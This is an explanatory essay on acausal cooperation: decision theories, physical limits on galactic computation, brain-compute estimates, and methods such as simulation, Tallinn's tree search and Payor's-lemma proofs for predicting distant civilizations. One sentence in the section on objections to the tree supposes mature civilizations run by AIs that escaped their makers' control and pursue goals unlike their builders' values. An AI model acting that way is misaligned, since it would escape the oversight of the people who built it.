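# How much of a mature civilization's computation would go to modeling acausal partners

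## What is being estimated and why a civilization would model strangers

In acausal cooperation, parties who can never exchange a signal serve each other's values, because each treats its own choice as evidence that the other will do the same, or as a condition for it. Philosophers were discussing the underlying argument by the 1970s, using puzzles about prisoners and duplicates. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld 2017) applied it to civilizations too far apart ever to affect each other. Such civilizations are acausal partners. To cooperate, each has to work out what the other wants without asking, which takes computation.

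A mature civilization has reached the limits physics sets on technology and commands the energy of about a galaxy. Its modeling share is the fraction of its computation that it uses to predict acausal partners, by any method from a written argument to a full simulation of another world. It could model partners on an enormous scale, but a tiny fraction of its computers might suffice. The share matters morally because a detailed enough simulation might contain minds that have experiences.

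### Two players who reason alike

Two players sit in separate rooms. Each can keep $3, or give it up, in which case the experimenter pays the other player $6. If both give, each leaves with $6. If both keep, each leaves with $3. If one keeps and the other gives, the keeper leaves with $9 and the giver with nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each player earns $3 more by keeping, whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both give than if both keep.

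If the players are exact copies who reason by fixed rules in identical rooms, they cannot choose differently. Each player can be certain that the copy will make the same choice, so giving earns $6 and keeping earns $3. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter named this way of thinking superrationality in 1983. He also tried a twenty-player version on his friends and colleagues, and fourteen defected.

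Most pairs of players are not copies, and the argument for giving weakens as they become less alike. If *p* is the chance that the other player gives when this one gives, and *q* is the chance that the other gives when this one keeps, then giving is worth 6*p* dollars on average and keeping is worth 6*q* + 3. Players who make the same choice 80% of the time expect $4.80 from giving and $4.20 from keeping. At 70%, they expect $4.20 from giving and $4.80 from keeping. Oesterheld shows that, in general, giving is better when the gift's value to the receiver exceeds the giver's loss divided by *p* − *q*. Weakly correlated players should therefore cooperate only when the gains are large compared with what they give up.

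### Who accepts the argument

Decision theorists disagree about whether *p* and *q* belong in the calculation. Under evidential decision theory, an agent picks the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out, so it takes full account of the correlation. Under functional decision theory, an agent treats its choice as the output of a procedure and asks which output would be best everywhere that procedure runs. Copies run the same procedure, so this theory also favors giving. Under causal decision theory, an agent counts only what its act brings about. It can't influence the other player's choice, so it keeps the money. Armstrong argues in *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) that cooperating with a causal decision theorist would be foolish, because they will not cooperate in return. Some variants of causal theory also recommend cooperating with an identical agent, though, as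 Treutlein notes in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023).

The causal theorist argues that an agent's choice has no effect on what its copy decides in another room. If the copy gave, keeping would have paid $9 instead of $6, and if the copy kept, giving would have paid nothing. No experiment can refute this argument, because the dispute is about what would have followed from choices nobody made. If two identical agents cooperate and collect $6 each, the causal theorist can still reply that each could have had more.

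Critics often say the evidential side confuses symptoms with causes. Suppose a gene both causes throat abscesses and gives people a taste for chewing gum, while gum itself protects the throat. Gum-chewers die more often, but refusing gum because of this would be silly. Oesterheld replies that similar reasoners are correlated for a different reason. The gene influences the decision to chew, whereas two copies reach the same answer because they perform the same computation, as two calculators do. Several decision theories make this distinction, and their followers chew the gum and still cooperate with a copy of themselves.

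Professional opinion leans toward the causal view. A survey of philosophers published in 2014 asked about Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a fortune in a closed box only if it foresaw that the player would leave a second, smaller prize behind. About 30% would take both prizes, the causal answer, and about 20% would take only the closed box. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends the causal answer for two embezzlers who must act separately and who know little about how the other makes decisions. Such ignorance also matters for distant civilizations, because a civilization that knows nothing of how its partners reason has little reason to think their choices correlate with its own.

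Causal theorists accept part of the evidential conclusion. If a causal theorist learns that someone will copy her tonight and that she will play against the copies tomorrow, she has good reason to commit now to cooperating, because her commitment will affect what the copies are like. This reason doesn't apply to the partners considered here, who are strangers that already exist elsewhere and that she can't causally influence.

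If mature civilizations end up reasoning causally, the modeling share is close to zero, whether or not causal decision theory is correct. A civilization that is uncertain and gives some credence to an evidential or functional theory might still do a little modeling of partners. Treutlein has argued that in a large enough universe, the non-causal theories dominate a calculation that weighs each theory by its credence.

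### Why a very large universe changes the sums

On Earth the argument seldom has much force, because people rarely meet anyone who reasons nearly as they do, and when they cooperate they can usually rely on reputation and repeated dealings. Oesterheld holds that the argument does have force in a very large universe. Several theories in physics imply that the universe is that large. Space may extend without limit, inflation may produce many universes, or quantum mechanics may describe many branching worlds. Any of these would put many civilizations permanently out of each other's reach.

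His figures are illustrative. Suppose 99.99% of agents have never thought about any of this and do not correlate with a given agent at all, but that agent's cooperation makes each of a billion others 1% more likely to cooperate. It should then expect ten million additional cooperators. Near-copies are far rarer, and they probably share its values already, so it has little to trade with them.

Oesterheld compares this to drawing from a box of a million balls, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue. Any given ball is unlikely to be blue, but the box almost certainly contains many blue balls, so this differs from betting on a tiny chance of a huge prize. The comparison depends on the agents' decisions being mostly independent of one another.

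The agents also need something worth exchanging. Oesterheld imagines an agent that cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. It can do one more unit of good by its own values, or a hundred units by the values of distant agents who care about art, science and happy societies. Elsewhere, an agent devoted to art faces the reverse choice. If their decisions correlate, both gain by serving the other's cause.

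Even in a very large universe, cooperating with distant agents may be a mistake. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that agents may correlate much more strongly with those who share their values than with those who do not. Suppose that helping others does *g* times as much good as serving one's own values, and that every helper divides its help among value systems according to how common they are. An agent's decision to cooperate is then evidence that agents with other values are more likely to help its cause, but also that agents who share its values are more likely to stop working for it. If its value system is a small minority, cooperation is worthwhile only when *g* exceeds the ratio of its correlation with like-minded agents to its correlation with the others. The number of agents cancels out, so if *g* is three and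 the correlation is five times stronger among the like-minded, cooperation is a mistake however many civilizations exist.

Nobody knows that ratio. Oesterheld expects values and ways of reasoning to vary largely independently, which would keep the ratio near one. DiGiovanni's doubts apply mainly to humans and early AIs, though he thinks they probably extend to advanced superintelligences.

### What a civilization has to predict

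Helping a stranger requires knowing what would count as help. Some strangers can't be helped at all. Oesterheld imagines a species, the Namuhs, who care only about other Namuhs and can exist only under different laws of physics, so nothing done here could matter to them. Others are hard to help because their values are intricate. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and decision theory, gives the example of boredom: a future built to satisfy every human value except the dislike of repetition might replay one excellent experience forever. Oesterheld thinks this overstates the difficulty, since a rough picture of someone's values can still lead to a much better result than none. But a more accurate picture should allow better help, so a civilization with computers to spare has a reason to improve it.

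Whether a partner needs to reciprocate depends on the form of cooperation. In Oesterheld's version, no particular partner has to return the help. A civilization may help one that could never help it, because doing so is evidence that other civilizations, perhaps ones it cannot help, are helping it. It should exclude only agents that do not cooperate on such grounds at all. So it needs some idea of how common cooperators are and what they tend to value, but it doesn't need to check each one.

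Acausal trade in the narrower sense requires more, because each side cooperates only if the other does and must therefore predict the other's decision. The LessWrong page on *acausal trade* describes agents who cannot rely on reputation or retaliation and cooperate only because each knows that the other can somehow predict its behavior. Mutual prediction could lead to an endless regress, since predicting the partner means predicting the partner's prediction, and so on.

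Researchers have found ways for computer programs that can read each other's source code to avoid modeling each other endlessly. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes programs that cooperate after finding a mathematical proof that the opponent will, and others that run the opponent's code and respond to the result. The simulating programs have a small probability of acting without simulating anything, so the chain of simulations ends. Distant civilizations are in a harder position because neither can read the other's code. Each would have to reconstruct its partner's way of deciding from general knowledge before it could prove or simulate anything.

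Better prediction can also remove a player's reason to cooperate. Oesterheld imagines players in a one-shot game of this kind who mail in their choices. A postal worker with an almost perfect record tells one of them that eighteen of the nineteen others will defect. The player's own choice is then no longer useful evidence about theirs, so the reason to cooperate disappears. The same would happen if the postal worker said that most of the others would cooperate. Real players behave somewhat like this. In experiments that Oesterheld cites, 97% defected when told that the other player had defected, 84% when told that the other had cooperated, and 63% when told nothing. Psychologists usually attribute this pattern to irrationality.

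A civilization that follows plain evidential decision theory should thus learn what its partners value but be wary of computing what they decide. An updateless civilization, which acts on the policy it would have committed to before learning a partner's decision, can simulate that decision in full and still cooperate. The choice of decision theory therefore affects which computations a civilization would want to run, as well as whether it would run any.

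### One partner or the whole distribution

A civilization could try to model one particular partner, including its biology, history, institutions and the decision it reaches. Or it could estimate a distribution, meaning how common different values are among civilizations. Similarly, a pollster can estimate a national vote fairly accurately without knowing how a particular person will vote.

To cooperate through correlation, a civilization only needs to know the distribution of its partners' values. Oesterheld points out that it need not know whether it has benefited a particular species, as long as it benefits many cooperators. How precise its estimate must be depends on how values are spread out. If they form a few tight clusters that are far apart, a slightly wrong estimate helps nobody, but if they fill a compact region, it still helps someone with slightly different values. To learn which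 is the case, he suggests, a civilization could start from the values it finds at home, and it could study the processes that produce values, such as biological and cultural evolution, to estimate what they would produce elsewhere. Treutlein builds uncertainty about others' values into a formal bargaining model.

The computation needed to model partners one at a time grows with their number, which may have no limit in a very large universe, while one good estimate of their distribution covers them all. Conditional trade favors modeling partners individually, because each partner's particular decision matters. But a civilization that cannot observe any partner cannot single one out, so it might have to model kinds of partner instead and weight each kind by how common it expects that kind to be.

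### From a share of computation to a number of minds

Four quantities turn the modeling share into a population:

**minds existing at once = R × s × m / k**

R is the number of operations (useful elementary computing steps) the civilization performs per second, and s is the share of them that goes to modeling acausal partners. The sentient fraction, m, is the part of that modeling computation that runs minds with experiences, and k is the number of operations per second needed to run one human-like mind. Nobody has observed any of these four quantities. For illustration, suppose R is 10^30, s and m are each one percent, and k is 10^16. The formula, Rsm/k, then gives ten billion minds, somewhat more than the number of people now alive. Because the factors multiply, a thousandfold error in any one of them changes the answer a thousandfold. If the civilization rejects acausal reasoning, the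 answer is close to zero however much computing power it has.

The share s includes only computation that the civilization performs to predict acausal partners. It excludes simulations the civilization runs for entertainment or because it thinks the lives inside them are worth having. Reruns of its own past count if the aim is to find out what evolution tends to produce on other planets, but not if the only aim is to learn its own history.

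A proposal by the writer Paul Almond is a borderline case. He suggested that a civilization might simulate many others and treat their inhabitants kindly, as evidence that its own simulators, if it has any, are doing the same. The motive is acausal, but treating the inhabitants kindly doesn't help predict a partner, so the computation used for it doesn't count toward s.

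## How much computation a galaxy offers

Of the four quantities in the formula, physics constrains R, the number of operations per second, most directly. A computer turns the energy it uses into heat, and thermodynamics sets a minimum on the heat that certain computing steps release. That minimum and the light output of a galaxy's stars together limit how many of those steps a civilization running on starlight could perform per second.

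### The cost of erasing a bit

To erase a bit is to set it to zero whatever it held before. Two possible states become one, so the memory's entropy, a measure of disorder, falls by k_B ln 2, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. The second law of thermodynamics requires the entropy of the surroundings to rise by at least as much, so erasing a bit takes at least **k_B T ln 2** joules when the surroundings are at temperature T. The physicist Rolf Landauer published this result, now called Landauer's limit, in 1961. The minimum is 3 × 10^-21 joules at 300 K, about room temperature, and a tenth of that at 30 K.

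Suppose a civilization captures all the starlight of a galaxy, taken here as 10^37 watts, or 26 billion times the Sun's output, and runs its computers at 30 K. Erasing one bit takes 2.9 × 10^-22 joules, so the civilization can erase about 3 × 10^58 bits per second. If each useful operation takes 100 erasures, R is about 3 × 10^56 operations per second. Over a billion years, or 3 × 10^16 seconds, the civilization performs about 10^73 operations, which is its total budget, B. Losses in converting the light hardly matter, since an ideal engine between a star's surface and a 30 K radiator turns more than 99% of the heat into work.

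Estimates for single stars fit these figures. According to *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023), computers at 290 K that used 90% of the Sun's light could perform at most about 10^47 bit operations per second. Scaling that to 26 billion suns and a temperature of 30 K again gives nearly 3 × 10^58 bit operations per second. Both calculations start from Landauer's limit, so their agreement checks only the arithmetic.

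The figure of 100 erasures per operation is a guess. The same paper assumes about 1,000 bit operations for one floating-point operation (a single sum or product of two numbers with decimal places), because multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes roughly 32 × 32 bit operations. If each of these erased a bit, R would fall to 3 × 10^55.

### Colder computers need bigger radiators

A colder computer can do more computation per joule, but its heat is harder to shed because a surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. At 30 K, a square meter gives off about 0.05 watts, one ten-thousandth of what it gives off at 300 K. The table below assumes that every star is like the Sun and has its own radiating shell.

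| Temperature | Erasures per second | R (operations per second) | Radius of each shell (Earth–Sun distances) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 3 × 10^57 | 3 × 10^55 | 1.7 |
| 30 K | 3 × 10^58 | 3 × 10^56 | 170 |
| 3 K | 3 × 10^59 | 3 × 10^57 | 30,000 |

A shell at 3 K would have a radius of half a light-year. It has to be this large partly because radiation left over from the early universe fills space at 2.7 K, so a surface at 3 K absorbs about two-thirds as much heat as it emits. *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016), a paper on galaxy-spanning civilizations, treats the temperature of this radiation as the minimum temperature for waste heat.

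A civilization may run out of matter well before it reaches the floor. *Dyson Spheres* (2020) describes a 390 K shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun that is 93% efficient. Enlarging it to reach 99% efficiency at the same thickness would take 2.4 times the mass of the Sun, and an equally thick shell at 30 K would take more than 30 solar masses. The 30 K figure therefore assumes very thin panels. At one gram per square meter, much lighter than kitchen foil, a 30 K shell around a sunlike star would have about 1.4 times the mass of the Earth.

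If the radiators can't grow, using more energy per second heats them, so erasures per second rise less than proportionally. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2016), show that erasures per second rise as the three-quarter power of the energy used per second. Doubling that energy yields about 68% more erasures.

Nesting shells, so that the outer computers run on the waste heat of the inner ones, does not get around this limit. A shell at temperature T that receives power P from a hotter shell at T′ can perform at most P/(k_B ln 2) × (1/T − 1/T′) erasures per second. When these rates are summed, the intermediate temperatures cancel, and the total depends only on the star and the coldest shell. Thermal radiation carries a third more entropy than the simple formula implies, so the minimum energy per erasure for a radiating sphere is three-quarters of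 k_B T ln 2, as *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) explains. This correction is negligible next to the uncertainty about temperature.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, and a computer can avoid most erasing. The physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any calculation can run reversibly. The machine keeps every intermediate result, copies out the answer, and then retraces its steps until its memory returns to its starting state. Only setting up the input and writing the answer produce entropy. A multiplication done this way might erase tens of bits instead of a thousand, which makes 100 a reasonable middle figure. Longer calculations could erase far fewer bits per operation. If a machine erased one bit per million operations, R would be 3 × 10^64, a hundred million times the figure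 above.

Even a reversible computer must use some energy, because heat and quantum tunneling occasionally flip a bit, and correcting the flip means erasing the record of it. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) point out in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that running the computer at a finite rate also dissipates energy through a kind of friction. This friction shrinks as each step takes longer, but errors accumulate with time. If a step of duration t loses a/t to friction and bt to errors, the total loss is lowest at t = √(a/b), where it equals 2√(ab). Nobody knows what a and b would be for a mature civilization's hardware, or therefore how far above 3 × 10^56 it could push R.

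A civilization's energy supply might also be larger. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a star like the Sun radiates only about 0.07% of its mass over its lifetime. A civilization that could convert matter entirely into energy would have more than a thousand times as much energy available.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, so a patient civilization might save its energy for later. The background radiation cools as space expands. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that after about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a floor near 3 × 10^-30 K, set by faint radiation that the accelerating expansion produces. A joule used then would erase about 10^30 times as many bits as a joule used now. This is the basis of their aestivation hypothesis, named after the summer dormancy of animals, which holds that astronomers see no aliens because the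 oldest civilizations have secured their resources and are dormant until the universe is colder.

The full factor of 10^30 is not practically achievable, because at the lowest temperature a civilization as large as a supercluster of galaxies would need about 10^17 years to radiate away the entropy of one erased bit. Sandberg and colleagues regard 10^-8 K as more realistic, since below that temperature most errors come from tunneling rather than heat and further cooling doesn't help. At that temperature, a supercluster-sized civilization could run on ten billion watts, the output of a large power plant, for more than 10^44 years and erase 10^93 bits. The galaxy at 30 K erases about 10^75 bits in a billion years. The supercluster's greater mass and the conversion of matter into energy explain part of the difference, and cooling accounts for a factor of three billion.

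Bennett and colleagues reply that there is no reason to wait. On their account, erasing a bit uses up order, or negentropy, which is the difference between a system's entropy and the most it could have with the same energy. One bit of negentropy is enough to erase one bit at any time, however warm or cold the background is. For example, an engine driven by heat flowing from a hot tank to a cold one can erase bits and put the entropy into the cold tank until the two temperatures are equal. No heat goes into space, so the temperature of space doesn't matter. The present universe is full of such imbalances. They argue that Sandberg and colleagues implicitly assumed an energy store that can do a great deal of work but cannot absorb any entropy.

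Waiting would help a civilization only once it controlled all the matter it could reach and had brought all of it to a single temperature. The number of erasures it could still perform would then be roughly proportional to 1/T, where T is the background temperature when it acts, as the hypothesis says. Using each small fall in temperature as it happened would gain almost nothing, since a fall of ΔT allows erasures only in proportion to (ΔT/T)². Even then, the civilization could wall off some of the background radiation as a new cold store and delay waiting until it had used all the matter within reach. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores the thinning of the background radiation, among other things, and they are unsure whether waiting would ever help in a more realistic universe.

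Bennett and colleagues' reply removes the reason for sleeping through the present era, but it does not make 10^73 operations a maximum. The 30 K radiators assumed above send entropy into the background, where the civilization can never recover it, and Bennett and colleagues agree that doing this too early sacrifices later computation. A more careful civilization would put its entropy into matter it controls. The 10^73 figure assumes a billion years of starlight, ordinary radiators and no attempt to economize.

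### What a mind costs

*Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom 2003) makes the best-known comparison of such budgets with the computation that minds require. It uses the writer Robert Bradbury's rough figure of 10^42 operations per second for a computer with the mass of a large planet. If that computer were a ball the size of Jupiter and erased 100 bits per operation, it would have to glow at about 6,500 K, hotter than the surface of the Sun, to shed its heat. Its matter would therefore have to be spread out, or nearly all of its computing would have to be reversible. The galactic R of 3 × 10^56 equals the output of about 300 trillion of these machines.

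Bostrom estimates the brain's operations per second in two ways. Engineers had already reproduced how the retina handles contrast, and scaling up from that gives 10^14. An estimate from the number of synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and how often they fire gives 10^16 to 10^17. For the entire mental history of humankind, he multiplies 100 billion people by 50 years each, 30 million seconds per year and 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second, and writes the result as 10^33 to 10^36 operations.

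The multiplication is wrong. A hundred billion lives of 50 years contain 1.5 × 10^20 seconds, so the range should be 1.5 × 10^34 to 1.5 × 10^37, fifteen times higher at both ends. An earlier draft, *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (2001), has a similar shortfall and also counts only 3 million seconds in a year, a tenth of the true number. Bostrom says that a planetary computer could run the whole history with less than a millionth of its power for one second. That is true only if simulating a brain takes less than about 7 × 10^15 operations per second. At the top of his range, the simulation would take fifteen millionths. His argument requires only that such simulations use a small share of the available computing power, and they still do.

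*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives a fuller estimate, for which Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts. His main method multiplies the number of signals crossing synapses, perhaps 10^13 to 10^15 per second, by 1 to 100 floating-point operations each, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. He thinks 10^15 is more likely than not enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed below 10%.

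One reason for that upper figure is Landauer's limit, which implies that a brain running on about 20 watts at body temperature can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, since a brain need not erase bits to compute, but he thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed such a bound.

An estimate based on counting synapses could be too low or too high. If a model had to update every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a signal arrived, it would need at least 10^17 to 10^18 operations per second. But someone who didn't understand a modern graphics chip and counted one operation per transistor per clock tick would estimate that it performs 2 × 10^19 operations per second, when it performs about 10^14. Carlsmith finds the reasons for lower figures more persuasive.

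The worked figures set k, the computation needed per mind, at 10^16 operations per second, toward the upper end of his range. His estimates are for matching human performance at tasks. A program might do that without having experiences, or experiences might require details of the brain that performance does not. At a k of 10^16, a history of humankind that includes only the brains takes 1.5 × 10^36 operations, or about 10^36. The total computation available would be enough for roughly 10^37 such histories.

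If a civilization used all of R to run human-like minds, it could run R/k, or about 3 × 10^40, at once. Each would use 0.3 milliwatts, compared with the brain's 20 watts. The maximum would be 3 × 10^43 if k were 10^13, 3 × 10^39 if k were 10^17, and 3 × 10^35 if k were 10^21. A civilization with other uses for its computers would run far fewer.

The 10^36 operations for a minds-only history are closer to a minimum for simulating a human-like species person by person. Bostrom argues that simulating the surroundings would add little computation, because the senses take in only about 10^8 bits per second and a simulator can fill in microscopic details when someone looks. But his simulators only have to keep their inhabitants from noticing anything odd. A civilization that wants to predict a partner needs its simulated history to unfold as a real one might, and processes nobody observes can change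 history by causing an epidemic or a failed harvest.

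## Ways to predict a distant civilization and what each costs

Writers on acausal cooperation often assume a good predictor without explaining how it works. As Kovarik (2024) notes, this leaves room for the worry that scenarios such as Newcomb's problem are incoherent. A mature civilization has to predict its partners from what it knows about physics, biology, logic and its own past. It could do this in at least five ways, which range from using about as much computation as one person does in a career to using the whole output of a galaxy.

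### Five methods, from cheapest to most expensive

An abstract argument starts from features that nearly all civilizations share. For example, any species that builds computers has to cooperate in large groups, so it probably has some norm against theft. A formal proof is a stricter argument that derives what a partner will do from assumptions about how it decides.

A statistical model tracks how common each trait or value is in each group, without modeling individuals, and applies rules for how selection, imitation and conquest change those numbers. A civilization can estimate how often each kind of value prevails by running the model from many starting points.

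A coarse simulation includes individuals but replaces each brain with a simple rule for making choices. A detailed simulation runs every person's whole brain and the parts of the planet that affect them, from the origin of the species until it builds machines more capable than itself. Full emulation reproduces every operation a mature partner performs.

| Method | Illustrative job | Operations | Share of a 10^73 budget |
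|---|---|---|---|
| Argument or proof | One human-like mind thinks for 30 years | 10^25 | 10^-48 |
| Statistical model | A billion histories, each following 10,000 traits in a million groups for 100,000 years | 10^26 | 10^-47 |
| Coarse simulation | One history of 100 billion simplified people | 10^30 | 10^-43 |
| Detailed simulation | One history of 100 billion people with full brains | at least 10^36 | 10^-37 |
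| Full emulation | The whole active life of a mature peer | at least 10^73 | all of it, or more |

These jobs are illustrations. The table keeps the figure of 10^16 operations per second for a human-like mind, and assumes that updating one trait for one year takes 100 operations and that a simplified person takes a millionth of the computation of a brain. Any of the first three totals could be wrong by a factor of a million, which could change their order. For example, if a million minds worked on the argument instead of one, it would take 10^31 operations, more than the coarse simulation. The figure for a detailed simulation is a minimum because it counts only the brains.

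The computing budget easily covers every method except full emulation. Even a billion detailed histories would use only 10^-28 of it. Full emulation fails because the two civilizations are the same size and reproducing each of the partner's operations takes at least one operation. Emulating the partner's whole lifetime would therefore use up the budget and leave nothing for acting on the result.

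Copying smaller targets is feasible. Copying the first thousand years of a peer's billion-year life would take a millionth of the budget, or 10^67 operations. Copying a civilization that never expanded beyond a single sunlike star would take about 4 × 10^-11 of the budget.

### Tallinn's search through possible histories

Simulating many detailed histories takes less computation if they share a beginning. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and investor who helped create Skype, used this idea in *Why Now?* (2012), a talk at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. He argued that superintelligences, meaning minds far more capable than any human, might look for one another by simulating one another's origins. He offered this as a hypothesis, not a prediction.

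Tallinn assumes that a computer could in principle reproduce everything that happens in the universe. A distant superintelligence is then a computation that its atoms carry out, and communicating with it means interacting with that computation. Light travels slowly compared with how fast such a mind thinks, signals can't reach some regions, and travel wastes energy. It would therefore be more practical for a superintelligence to run a copy of the other one and interact with the copy. If each did this accurately, the result could be indistinguishable from a conversation.

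A superintelligence would first have to find out which minds to copy. Tallinn suggests that it would search the space of possible minds by simulating many physically possible superintelligences, one after another, and keeping those that seemed most interesting and useful. To avoid computing anything twice, it would use a tree search, which simulates any shared past only once. It would run one history up to the creation of a superintelligence, back up one step and compute a slightly different ending, then back up two steps and do the same, and so on.

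Tallinn gave no numbers, but a small example illustrates the effect. Suppose the simulators run one shared decade followed by ten more, and split every history in two at the start of each later decade. The tree has one run of the first decade, two of the second, four of the third, and so on up to 1,024 of the eleventh, for a total of 2,047 decade-runs. Running the 1,024 histories separately would take 1,024 × 11 = 11,264 decade-runs, about 5.5 times as many. About half of the tree's decade-runs are in the last decade.

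The tree saves more computation when the shared past is longer. If a thousand shared decades came before the ten branching ones, the tree would take 3,046 decade-runs and the separate histories about 1.03 million, or 340 times as many. The search also needs little memory, because the simulators back up one step at a time and keep only one saved state for each branching point on the history they are currently running.

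For a species like humans, rerunning the last decade of a minds-only history takes about a sixtieth of the computation of simulating the whole history, and rerunning the last century takes about a tenth.

The simulators also learn less from a rerun than from a fresh history. All 1,024 endings in the example share their first decade, so anything unusual in that decade affects all of them. Varying the last century of human history wouldn't show what a species with a different biology would come to value. A search for acausal partners needs a separate tree for each kind of species, and sharing saves computation only within each tree.

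The conversation at the end of Tallinn's proposal could take far more computation than the search. The search can stop when a history produces a superintelligence, but talking to a mature one requires emulating it, or at least the parts that decide what to say.

### Objections to the tree

Tallinn mainly wanted to explain why people find themselves living so close to what may be the most important event in history. If superintelligences run many such trees, most simulated moments come shortly before a superintelligence appears, so it's not surprising to be living in one of them. Readers of the talk soon objected that the tree would put most people much closer to that event than we seem to be. If the number of branches doubles at regular intervals, the share of simulated moments more than *n* intervals before the end is about 2^-n. With ten-year intervals, about one moment in eight falls more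 than thirty years before the end. With one-day intervals, the share more than a year before the end is about 10^-110. On this view, the most efficient search would branch constantly, and nearly everyone in it would live within seconds of the transition, but the objectors thought that people in 2012 were years or decades away from it.

The objection depends on constant branching being efficient, and it probably isn't. Two histories that separate one second before the end will finish almost identically, so the simulators would learn almost nothing from running the second one. Branching earlier makes more sense because differences have time to grow. If values take decades to diverge, most branches would start decades before the end. Tree search saves computation at any branching rate, although Tallinn's explanation of the present depends on a particular one.

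Another reply was that a person inside a simulation can infer little about the shape of the tree from knowing which decade they live in. A tree that ends in their decade could contain as many people in exactly their situation as a tree that continues for another stage, or as a set of complete histories that the simulators ran separately. The person would have to choose between these possibilities on other grounds.

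Some readers doubted that superintelligences would devote much computation to modeling the period before the transition, because those that want to deal with other superintelligences might prefer to model mature minds. The usual answer is that modeling origins helps predict which superintelligences are likely to exist. A character in Tallinn's talk says that the programmers who shape the first such machine determine what happens afterward. If that is right, the years in which they work are the most informative part of a history. Those years matter even more if AIs that their makers failed to control run many of the mature civilizations, because the goals of those AIs could differ greatly from the values of the species that built them.

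The two approaches also require very different amounts of computation. Simulating the last century of a human-like history takes about 10^35 operations, while simulating a thousand years of a mature civilization takes 10^67. A civilization could run vast numbers of the shorter simulations but at most a million of the longer ones. It could reduce the computation further by using statistical models for the early history and simulating people in detail only when the transition is near.

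### Arguments in place of simulations

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who has proved theorems about cooperation between programs, argues in *Acausal normalcy* (2023) that two civilizations that could have something to offer each other would need much less computation to write arguments or proofs about each other than to simulate each other. He reasons that if civilization A simulates civilization B while B is simulating A, the nested simulations never end, but an argument about the other's argument can be finite.

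Nesting is a serious problem for civilizations of equal size. Suppose A and B each use 1% of their computation to copy the other. A's copy of B can contain at most 1% of B's operations, the copy of A inside that copy at most 0.01% of A's, and so on. At the thirty-sixth level, only about ten operations are left. Each copy does less computation than its original, so it may reach a different decision.

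Critch prefers to end the regress with Payor's lemma, named after James Payor. Let *x* be the statement that everyone in a group cooperates, and let □*x* mean that the group can prove *x*. Call the group trustworthy if □*x* → *x*, meaning that it cooperates if it can prove that it will. The lemma states that **if one can prove □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, then one can prove *x***. In words, if a group provably cooperates whenever it can prove itself trustworthy, then it cooperates. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (Critch, 2023) gives the proof without symbols. A group that cooperates is trustworthy, so a group that can prove it will cooperate can also prove that it is trustworthy. By assumption, it then cooperates. So the group cooperates if it can prove that it will, which means it is trustworthy. This reasoning proves that the group is trustworthy, so by assumption it cooperates.

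In this proof, no player has to simulate another. According to *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, the argument takes about six lines of logic, while earlier proofs took about eighteen because they relied on Löb's theorem, a result about statements that refer to their own provability. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) compares the proofs by how many layers of imagined worlds each requires. Payor's approach needs two layers, roughly one player imagining the other imagining them, and Löb's needs four.

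Such proofs would be of little practical use if they required unlimited time. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited memory and speed. Some earlier programs cooperated only when the opponent's code was identical to their own, so a trivial difference prevented cooperation. Critch showed that agents that rely on proofs can cooperate across many different implementations.

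To use Payor's lemma, someone also has to establish that every member of the group will cooperate once it has verified the group's trustworthiness. A civilization that can't read its partners' code has to estimate how many of them would do so. The proof itself takes almost no computation, but getting evidence for that premise may require a method that takes more.

*Acausal normalcy* uses formal proofs as its examples, but *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) explains that cooperation through Löb's theorem can fail when two players reason from slightly different axioms, even if each thinks both sets are very probably sound. Payor's lemma looks easier to extend to probabilities, but nobody has yet turned such an extension into a general procedure for making decisions.

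Critch also thinks that civilizations should work out what civilizations in general would value and provide that, rather than trade with partners one at a time, because many partners would then reward them at once. He expects some widely shared norms to be simple, such as respecting boundaries and asking consent before crossing them, and he thinks human moral philosophers have long been looking for these norms in a rough way. A reader wondered whether this was the same as Oesterheld's form of cooperation, which also requires no simulations.

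### Whether some simulation would still pay

Even if arguments are the most efficient method, a civilization might use others as well. In the discussion of Critch's essay, one reader replied that each method probably has diminishing returns, so a civilization would run at least some simulations after learning most of what it could from arguments, which take little computation. The figures above make this plausible. A detailed history takes a hundred billion times as much computation as the thirty-year argument, but that is only 10^-37 of the budget, so the information doesn't need to be worth much to justify it.

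The same reader pointed out that simulations need not be nested. When a simulated civilization starts to simulate its partner, the outer simulator can insert the result of a separate run, or a guess at it, instead of running another simulation inside the first. The inserted result may not exactly match what the inner simulation would have produced. The simulator could adjust it until the two agreed, though several results, or none, may be consistent in this way.

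Simulations may also influence partners who reject acausal reasoning. A causal decision theorist who thinks she might be living in a simulation has an ordinary causal reason to take the simulators into account, because her choice may affect what they learn and do. Tallinn similarly advises people who suspect they are simulated to keep acting as if their choices matter. An argument that a partner writes about her in private has no such effect on her, unless she cares about its conclusion for other reasons.

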